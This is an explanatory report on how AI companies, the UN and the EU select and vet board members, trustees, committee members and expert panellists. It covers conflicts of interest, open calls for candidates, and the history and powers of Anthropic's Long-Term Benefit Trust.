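# How AI organisations vet and select board members and advisers

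## What the seats are and what vetting checks

Organisations that build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) appoint people to oversee or advise them. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board of directors and have added other bodies, such as a safety committee at OpenAI and an outside trust at Anthropic. Governments and the United Nations also appoint experts to advise them on AI. Vetting is the checking done before such an appointment. It covers whether candidates can do the work, how they behaved in earlier roles, their beliefs and ties, and whether any private interest could bias them.

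How closely to vet a candidate depends on what the seat allows its holder to do, and titles are a poor guide to that. One company's "committee" may be able to stop a product launch, while another's can only write a memo about it. Better guides are what the holder can decide, what confidential information they see and who they answer to.

### The seats and their powers

Directors sit on an organisation's board, which has legal power over it. They vote on its largest decisions, and they choose, supervise and can dismiss the chief executive. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors have a nearly unlimited right to company information, including advice from the company's lawyers, as Gasaway and Winter explain in *The Board Observer* (2025). Directors also owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which courts enforce, and loyalty includes keeping the company's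 secrets. In an ordinary company, directors answer to the stockholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. A nonprofit has no stockholders. The directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit, as OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Natasha McCauley, a director at the time, later testified that the board had little confidence that it was well informed, Courthouse News reports. So a board needs people who will notice when management has left out information, as well as people who vote sensibly on the information they receive.

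Trustees belong to a separate trust that holds certain powers over a company, but they neither run the company nor vote on its ordinary decisions. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust at Anthropic owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, a share that Anthropic intended to grow into a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter it, but that notice alone gives them far less information than a director gets. They must serve the trust's stated purpose, although a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without their consent. The harm from a badly chosen trustee comes later, through the directors the trustee helps to elect.

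Committee members are usually directors who do part of a board's work in a smaller group, and they have only the powers the board gives them. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. By September, Altman had left, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter was the new chair, and the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Under the 2025 memorandum, the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, so weak members could let a dangerous model be released. OpenAI's leaders brief the members on safety tests of major models, and the members answer to the nonprofit's board, on which they sit. Kolter has testified that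 the committee twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

An observer attends board meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. Gasaway and Winter note that a contract sets the observer's rights and duties, including the right to attend, the right to documents and the duty to keep them confidential. Observers owe the company no fiduciary duties. The contract often keeps the company's legal advice from them, because a company that shares such advice with an outsider usually loses the right to keep it out of court. It often keeps trade secrets from them too, particularly when an observer might come from a competitor. Most observers represent an investor and answer to it, but OpenAI uses the role differently. Under the memorandum, the chair of its safety committee must not be a director of the for-profit company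 but has "full observation rights" at that company's board meetings. The committee may not learn what the company is planning if its chair is inattentive, and an indiscreet observer at any company can leak its plans.

Advisers, whether they serve alone or on a council, have no power to make the organisation's decisions. The organisation chooses what to show them and can ignore their advice, and they owe it only what they have agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged its own responsibility in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which introduced a group of specialists in mental health and technology: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." When the council unanimously warned against an erotic mode for ChatGPT, OpenAI kept working on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI later shelved the project, after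 employees and investors had also objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

An adviser mainly contributes their reputation. A respected adviser can make a product look better examined than it was, and a controversial one can end the whole council, as happened in 2019 when Google cancelled an outside AI ethics council days after announcing it.

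Members of an expert panel have no vote either, but they write for a much wider readership. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity, representing neither an employer nor a government. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research and have no right to see companies' confidential material. The General Assembly appoints them and hears from their co-chairs up to twice a year. If a member biases the summary, the governments most at risk of being misled are those without their own experts to notice.

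### The four checks

Competence means the ability to do the work of the particular seat, which is narrower than distinction. A member of a safety committee has to follow an argument about test results, while a trustee mostly has to judge people. Past conduct is how the candidate behaved in earlier posts, such as whether they told the truth about their qualifications or kept confidences. Views are what the candidate has argued in public, and associations are their ties to people, groups, funders or movements. A conflict of interest is a personal, professional or financial interest that could bias how the candidate does the job.

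Each check draws on different evidence, so passing one is weak evidence that a candidate would pass the others. Published work shows competence but gives almost no clue to how someone treated their staff, and a person with a spotless employment record may still have a large shareholding that creates a conflict of interest.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most capable AI models. He lost the post almost at once. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If the Post's account is right, nobody doubted his competence,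 and he lost the post over a past job that anyone reading his CV could have found.

A candidate's link to one company can also count under two checks. Past employment at Anthropic is an association, while Anthropic shares that the candidate still owns would be a conflict of interest for anyone who tests Anthropic's models. Keeping the two apart is useful because the remedies differ. An organisation can often manage a conflict by having the person sell the holding or by recusal, which means staying out of the decisions concerned. *Identifying, managing and preventing conflict of interest* (Johnsøn, 2026) also lists reassignment of duties and restricted access. None of these remedies addresses a lie about a degree, and selling shares will not change a candidate's public reputation.

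Which check deserves the most time depends on the seat. For an adviser, it is probably the check on views and associations, since the organisation mainly gains the use of the adviser's name. Past conduct and conflicts of interest matter more for a director, who sees the company's secrets and votes on its largest deals.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Many governments use the definition of a conflict of interest in guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2003), whose members are mostly rich countries. A public official has a conflict when they have private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". If an official has let a private interest corrupt a decision, the OECD calls that misconduct, which is a separate and more serious matter. Declaring a conflict is therefore not an admission of misconduct.

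Ruth Tamm, an invented candidate, is a computer scientist who owns shares in a company that sells diagnostic AI to hospitals. A government wants her on a panel that approves AI systems for public services but currently deals only with transport. Her conflict of interest is potential, because the panel's decisions cannot affect her shares now but could if it took on hospitals.

A year later the government adds hospitals to the panel's work, and the company applies for approval. Tamm still owns the shares, so her conflict of interest is now actual. This would be true even if she were scrupulous and meant to vote against the company, because she has a private reason to vote for it and a duty to judge it fairly.

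Tamm sells the shares and sits out that application. Two years later the company applies with a new product, and she takes part in the review with no stake in the result. A newspaper then discovers her old shareholding. Readers can reasonably wonder whether she still has friends at the company or hopes for a job there. This is a perceived conflict, and it can damage trust in the panel's approval even if her judgement was sound.

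Official definitions of this last kind differ slightly. The 2003 guidelines call it an "apparent" conflict and confine it to cases where the private interest could not improperly influence the official. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, from Australia, requires only that people could reasonably believe there is such influence, and Johnsøn, who works at the OECD, now uses a similar test. The looser wording suits a selector better, because only Tamm could establish that the appearance is false. It still needs the word "reasonably", because almost any career looks suspicious to somebody.

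A person can also have a conflict without standing to gain anything. The Victorian Public Sector Commission uses the term "conflict of duty" for a clash between someone's public duties and their duty to another organisation. OpenAI's structure creates a similar conflict. Not For Private Gain points out that nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the for-profit company that the nonprofit is supposed to control.

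### Expertise against independence

A recurring difficulty in vetting for AI seats is that the people who know the most advanced models best have usually worked for the companies that build them, taken research money from them or invested in them. Only a few companies train such models, and people learn much of what an overseer needs to know on the job there, such as the ways a safety test can mislead. Independence means freedom from ties that would make a person answer to those they oversee or assess. A selector who insists on complete independence may end up with overseers who have to take the company's word on technical facts, while one who ignores it may end up with overseers who find it awkward or expensive to contradict their old colleagues.

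The field is small enough that one person can hold roles at several of its main organisations. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He is now a senior adviser at CAISI, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has announced that he has joined its board. In his government role he is to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's most qualified people out of model testing, which is CAISI's main work.

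Stricter rules would not remove the difficulty. The 2003 guidelines include a warning that too strict an approach may deter some people from seeking public office, and the OECD reasons that every official has legitimate private interests, so governments have to manage conflicts and cannot simply ban them. They may not manage them well. The OECD observes that people who move between government and industry bring skills with them, but only nine of its member countries collect figures on how often ministers take private-sector jobs in the field they used to oversee. A past tie can also bias someone against a company, since a researcher who left after a quarrel may be harder on it than a stranger would be.

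### The order of the steps

Burns lost his post over a fact that the department could have weighed before it chose him, and a sensible order of work makes that kind of mistake less likely. The organisation first writes down what the seat requires and decides whether to invite applications, because criteria written after a favourite has emerged tend to describe that person. It then decides whether sitting members, management or somebody outside will make the selection. The selectors check each candidate's record, which is largely a matter of fact, and then their views and associations, which take more judgement. Conflicts of interest come next, because judging them requires an exact account of the seat's duties and a full list of the candidate's ties, some of which the earlier checks will have found. Last, the organisation decides what to publish about the choice. In practice, selectors return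 to earlier steps, and they should ask in the first phone call about any conflict too large for recusal to resolve.

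## Setting criteria and inviting open applications

The United Nations filled the 40 seats on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call with published criteria. Governments set the criteria before anyone applied, and the UN released some figures about the applicants, so outsiders can follow most of the selection process. A few months earlier, the European Union opened a similar call for a panel that helps enforce its AI law, and it was much stricter about people who work for AI companies.

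### The UN's criteria

The UN General Assembly set the selection rules in paragraph 3 of its August 2025 resolution on the panel. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was to run the call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to choose them for their "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", for an interdisciplinary perspective, and for balance between regions and between women and men. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to anyone a government nominated. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company, and no UN employee could serve.

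Anyone can check those limits by counting, but the other rules are much looser. The resolution sets no threshold for outstanding expertise and gives no method for weighing it against regional balance. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* lists relevant subjects that range from machine learning and robotics to agriculture, smart cities and international law. That breadth suits a panel that reports on AI's effects on whole societies, but it also makes it very hard for a rejected applicant to show that the UN broke its own rules.

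Governments disagreed about how much say they should have. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. "Due consideration" reads like a compromise, since governments could put names forward and Guterres was free to turn them down.

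*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had recommended a much stricter rule. Nominations would have been open, but anyone with a current job in industry or government, or significant consulting income from either, would have been excluded. Former employees could still have applied, and companies would have given their views through a separate council. A group of 40 governments would have approved the final slate. The Assembly adopted neither the ban nor the group of governments, and the UN is the only employer whose staff its rules exclude.

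### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid post filled in a form and emailed a CV of at most three pages, in English. More than 2,600 applications arrived from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, as Lennon reported in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

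The UN received 2,600 applications for 40 seats, so about one in 65 applicants succeeded. Few applicants faced those odds, because reviewers judged merit first and the UN then chose the 40 with region, gender, discipline and level of development in mind. If 300 people applied from one country, the cap of two seats per country would let in at most one in 150, however good they were. If four people applied from another country and the UN chose one, the rate there would be one in four.

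The cap of two seats per nationality does little by itself, since it would have allowed a panel from just 20 countries. The members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. So the vaguer instruction to balance regions did far more than the cap to narrow the selection. More than 100 countries had applicants but no member on the panel.

The UN sorts the panel members' backgrounds into three broad groups (core technical AI, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics) and the world into five regions. With two genders, that makes 30 combinations for 40 seats, or about 1.3 seats each. The resolution does not require an even spread, but applicants still competed mostly against people of their own region, gender and field. The panel ended up with 19 women and 21 men.

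Judging merit first protects quality only if the reviewers set a standard and drop everyone below it before anyone looks at balance. If 400 applicants met such a standard, the UN could choose among them by region and gender and still get 40 people who can do the work. But if the reviewers only ranked the applicants, and someone then went down the ranking until the regions were balanced, the last few members could be much weaker than people the UN turned away. Outsiders cannot tell which method the UN used, because they have seen the criteria, the totals and the 40 names with short biographies, but not any scores, shortlist or reasons for rejection. The call promised to contact only "candidates under consideration".

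Guterres described the review as independent, but all three reviewing bodies also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so they now work alongside the people they recommended. The digital technology office coordinates the secretariat. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that this office has its own policy mandate, and they call for a firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work. This doesn't show that the reviewers were biased, but a few reviewers from outside the UN would have made the claim of independence easier to defend.

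The cap on nationality also does not limit how many members work in the same country, which is a weakness in a field where researchers move around so much. Only two members are American, but the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show six more with posts at American universities, listed under Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Together these eight are a fifth of the panel. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may well understand Senegal better than an American colleague would, but does not depend on the computers and funding available in Dakar. A selector who wants experience of local conditions should consider where people work as well as their nationality.

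The cap on affiliations applies to each employer separately, and Princeton and ETH Zurich both reached it. No cap applies to a whole sector, so the UN could, in theory, have appointed two people from each of 20 technology companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and the biographies include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Guterres told reporters that all members would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. Members therefore don't speak for their employers, but some still draw a salary from a company whose products the panel may assess. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest when they sought nomination, but Ahmed (2026) reported a later dispute over members' ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges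 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

### The vote and the objections

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Artificial Intelligence Panel on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

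The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and its main objection was to the panel itself, not the people on the list. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The objection came late, because the Assembly had created the panel by consensus less than six months before. The panel also has no power to regulate anything. Still, a government that thinks the UN should stay out of AI altogether had no reason to be won over by a careful choice of experts.

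The American delegation also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). This criticism has more force, because the UN narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40 in private. Other governments seem to have minded less. The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc for which Oweke had negotiated, repeated that the selection should be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based", praised the list's geographical spread and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

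Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that his close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", raised a potential conflict of interest. His UN biography describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission, so he appears to manage part of the bank's AI work rather than the bank itself. That is still a strong tie, since a senior employee of a state-owned bank has good reason not to embarrass the state.

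But Neznamov met the criteria. The resolution provides for government nominations and allows people who work for states and companies to serve. Ukraine was really objecting to the rules, and once governments had agreed to them, it had no good way to stop him. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one person without opposing the other 39. Voting this way protects individual scientists from governments that dislike their country, but it also lets a weak candidate win a seat because governments support the rest of the list.

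### The EU's rule on company ties

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Panel members can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a risk across the EU, and they advise on which models should be treated most strictly. Their alerts and advice could therefore lead to action against a particular company.

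| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and term | 40, for three years | 60, for two years, renewable |
| Call | 25 September to 31 October 2025 | June to 14 September 2025 |
| Expertise | AI and related fields, very broadly drawn | General-purpose AI, in at least one of eight listed areas |
| Nationality | At most two members each, with regional balance | One to three from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
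| Staff of AI companies | May serve | May not serve |
| Pay | None | For certain tasks |
| Who appoints | General Assembly | European Commission |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel, throughout their two-year term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is stricter. It extends the ban to contracts of any kind and applies it from the moment of application, so a Google DeepMind researcher could not apply first and promise to resign later. It also covers every provider of AI systems, however small, so a professor who consults for a start-up that sells CV-screening software would be ineligible.

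The ban does not cover some considerable ties. Someone who left an AI company a week before applying would qualify. Ruth Tamm, the invented computer scientist with shares in a diagnostic AI firm, would probably qualify too, because owning shares did not make her its employee or consultant. The Commission deals with such ties through a declaration form, on which applicants list their jobs, advisory posts and research funding over the past five years, their larger current shareholdings and any relevant interests of close family. Officials also check public information, such as publications. They can then reject a candidate with a conflict, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

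The Commission's October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version narrowed this to independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

The narrower rule is probably better. Oweke notes that industry funds much of AI research, so a ban on every conflict of interest would have shut out many academics or tempted officials to pretend that small conflicts did not exist.

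Members of the EU panel never have to judge their own employer's model, but none of them knows from current experience how a company tests its newest systems. The regulation partly makes up for this, because the AI Office can have the Commission demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports a member's request. The UN panel has no such power, and its members who work in industry are one of the few ways it can learn what goes on inside the companies, within whatever limits their employers set. Their presence also leaves the panel less distant from those companies, so a reader who finds a favourable passage about Google DeepMind's research in its report may reasonably wonder who drafted it.

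The EU's country quotas are also tighter than anything in the UN's rules. The European Commission reserves half the panel's seats for 30 countries, one each, before comparing applicants across borders, although it may leave out a country if no applicant from there meets the criteria. Its list of members includes nationals of all those countries except Liechtenstein, and seven countries have the maximum of three. So a fourth strong applicant from Germany or Sweden would have lost out to the only qualified applicant from a much smaller country. Gender counts for less than at the UN, since the Commission favours the underrepresented gender only when two candidates are equally qualified.

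The European Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), more than eight months after the deadline, while the UN took three and a half months. Both the Commission and the UN chose Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel.

### What an open call is good for, and how it fails

An open call brings in people the selectors have never met. Officials drawing up a list from memory would probably not have thought of Awa Bousso Dramé, an AI scientist from Cabo Verde who runs the company CoastGIS. Published criteria also give outsiders a standard for checking the appointments, which they lack when an organisation appoints people it already knows. A call produces spare candidates too. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not appoint and can replace a departing member from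 it, whereas the UN resolution has no such arrangement.

Large calls tend to turn into box-ticking. At ten minutes per application, 2,600 applications take one reader about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks, and a second reader doubles that. People reading at this speed look for what a three-page CV shows, such as job titles and prizes. They learn almost nothing about whether applicants meet deadlines or can admit to being wrong, which both matter a great deal on a panel that has to write a report together every year. A quick first sort is unavoidable with numbers like these, but selectors can then spend their time on references and interviews for the hundred or so applicants who remain.

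Governments can also turn an open call into a list of candidates they have approved. In Algeria, officials asked universities for a set number of applications by 20 October 2025 so that the higher education ministry could validate them, according to a notice from the University of Jijel. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told researchers to complete a "national validation step" by the same date, before they filled in the UN's form. The UN did not require this, and Algerian researchers could have applied directly, but those on state salaries may hesitate to bypass the ministry. No Algerian won a seat, and the UN would not have known from the applications who was missing. It could have asked on the form whether a government or employer had approved the application.

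Pay also affects who applies. A large company or a rich university can let an employee spend part of three years on unpaid work for the UN, and may welcome the prestige. A self-employed researcher, or one at a university with heavy teaching loads, may not be able to take on such work. The EU reduces this difficulty by paying members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests.

The worst kind of open call is one where the selector has already decided. It is hard to detect because it can look like an honest one from outside. Warning signs include a short deadline, criteria that match one person's CV, and criteria so broad that almost any choice will satisfy them. The UN allowed five weeks and set broad criteria. Nothing suggests that Guterres had chosen his 40 in advance, but without the scores he would struggle to prove that he had not.

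Selectors can protect themselves by writing down the scoring method and the minimum standard before the call opens. Reviewers should score applicants before they hear which candidates anyone favours, and the organisation should keep the scores so that an auditor can compare them with the final list. If staff have encouraged particular people to apply, the reviewers' file should record that. An organisation that already knows whom it wants should appoint that person openly and give its reasons, so that others don't waste time applying.

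## Selection by sitting members or management

AI companies usually find their own board members and advisers. At Anthropic, the trustees who choose some of the company's directors also choose new trustees. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors choose new directors. Nobody applies for these positions, and outsiders rarely learn who else the selectors considered.

Organisations have sensible reasons to let sitting members or managers choose new directors and advisers. Directors see confidential plans, so a company wants people it already has reason to trust. A prominent candidate, such as a former central banker, may not want to risk losing a public contest. Sitting members also know things about the work that a list of criteria leaves out. But people tend to pick people they know, and managers who take part are helping to choose the people whose job is to restrain them.

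### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic's early investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. Anthropic spent the time in between testing the legal design and looking for members. Its board ran the search, which took a year of interviews. The board wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits.

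Those qualities are reasonable to want in people who will mostly be judging other people, but they are almost impossible for outsiders to check, unlike the UN's limit of two members per country. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Frazier thinks the founders' part in picking the first group could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

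Anthropic's search supplied only the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sitting trustees elect later ones. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, compare this rule in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way many nonprofit hospitals choose directors. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them, but they can serve several in a row. Neil Buddy Shah has chaired the trust since it began.

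The trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about each appointment and consider their views, but they do not have to follow them. In practice the company's leaders may have more influence than that suggests. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust in 2025, he said conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had persuaded him that Anthropic took the risks of AI seriously. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and Dario's sister, and LTBT refers to the trust.

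Any careful candidate would want to meet the people they would oversee, but those people would also form an opinion of the candidate. If the chief executive told the trustees that he could not work with someone, the objection would carry weight. Three or four part-time trustees, who rely on the company for most of what they know, have little reason to insist on one candidate when they could look for another. Outsiders would not hear of the objection, whether or not the trustees accepted it.

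The rules on money are stricter. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, receive none of its profits and are paid "only for their time and service", according to Anthropic. The trust's own share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it. So a trustee gains nothing when the company's value rises, whereas many companies pay their directors partly in stock. A trustee who would miss the fee could still be anxious about annual renewal.

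The trustees also have a contractual right to ask for information and resources that reasonably serve the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues note that the company can refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid plainly unreasonable expense. The right gives trustees much more than the advance notices that come with their special stock, provided they know what to ask for.

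### The trust's members since 2023

The first trustees came from a fairly small circle. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had worked at GiveWell, which recommends charities. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity working in poor countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long seen advanced AI as a danger. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had national security expertise, and Paul Christiano was an AI safety researcher.

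Matheny and Christiano, the two trustees with the most direct knowledge of security and AI safety, left within eight months because of other work. The three remaining trustees, all from charities, then ran the body for more than a year.

| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Matheny, Christiano | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
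| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| By October 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Shah said Fontaine's experience would help as AI increasingly affected global security. Fontaine was appointed 18 months after Matheny left.

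Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) announced his arrival together with the departure of Bahl and Robinson, which left the trust smaller.

Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and later won the Nobel prize in economics, joined the trust in July. Critics continued to question the trust's structure, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. Anthropic still planned to add a fifth trustee, Asianet Newsable reported in *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October two seats were empty because Cuéllar had also left. Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, took one of them, according to UA.News'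 *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI, since a model may give different answers to the same question.

From December 2023 to late October 2026, the trust never had its full five members, and on average about a third of its seats were empty. Vacancies matter partly because the trustees elect one another. If a simple majority decides, two trustees can decide an election when only three are serving.

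The new members have made the trust much more varied. Only Shah remains from the founding group, and his colleagues in late October were a foreign policy specialist, an economist and a physicist. The three newcomers are well enough established that they would lose little by resigning, which is useful in an overseer. However, the trust no longer has a specialist in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

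The criticism seems fair, although people can take the danger seriously without having worked on it. Bernanke publicly recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The trustees' lack of experience would also matter less if they only chose directors, but they advise Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions about risk. A trustee who cannot follow a dispute over a safety test has to rely on whoever explains it. The trustees used to include someone who could follow such a dispute.

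Anthropic's announcements also emphasise how useful new trustees will be to the company. Bernanke is to contribute to its economic research, and Daniela Amodei said his judgement would improve its response to AI's effects on workers. She may well be right, but a selector who looks hard for usefulness may forget to check whether a candidate is willing to refuse the company something. A trustee who helps with research also starts to share responsibility for work he may later have to criticise.

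### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust gained its main power, electing directors, in stages. At first the trustees could choose one director out of five. Under the timetable Anthropic gave in 2024, they could choose a second from that July and a third, which would make a majority, from November. Anthropic argued that a young company works better with few people to answer to, and that moving slowly would let it correct mistakes in an untried design before much depended on it.

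The trustees appointed directors more slowly than the timetable allowed. They first chose Jay Kreps, the co-founder of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later they chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who had previously sat on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Shah praised Hastings's leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to "addressing AI's societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The trustees' choices did not form a majority of the board until Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, about 17 months after the trust could first have had one. The board then had seven seats, of which the trust elected four.

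That majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post that pieces together the company's arrangements from its legal filings. By leaving it empty, the trustees had given up their majority for more than four months, with three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. If the board ties, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks the tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

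The trust's choices have also all been senior executives at large companies: Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House who joined the board in February 2026. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a company that has to show regulators its products are safe before it can sell them, which is closer to the committee's work than most business experience. A board also needs people who have run big organisations. Even so, the trust took a narrow view of its purpose by choosing executives for all four seats, when it could have used one for somebody able to question the company's safety research directly.

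### Criticism of the trust and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's filings for its public share sale, which began in November 2026, set out the current rules. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that block. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to act through the directors they elect.

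The trust may need the consent of a board committee to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and Head Topics expects the founders to control it. Stokel-Walker also describes the trust as choosing four directors, but does not mention the consent requirement.

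She can sit on the nominating committee, which helps to pick directors, because of the trust that Anthropic created to check its management. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally expects a listed company to have independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that somebody else controls. Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains.

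Critics also doubt that the trust could survive a serious quarrel. A large enough share of the stockholders can change the trust's powers without its agreement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filings that the founders could do this if employees voted with them. They might never need to, because trustees who know that the founders can overrule them have a reason not to provoke them. The pseudonymous analyst loops found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished then, might commit the trust to electing directors in a particular way. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold the company to account on AI safety only up to a point.

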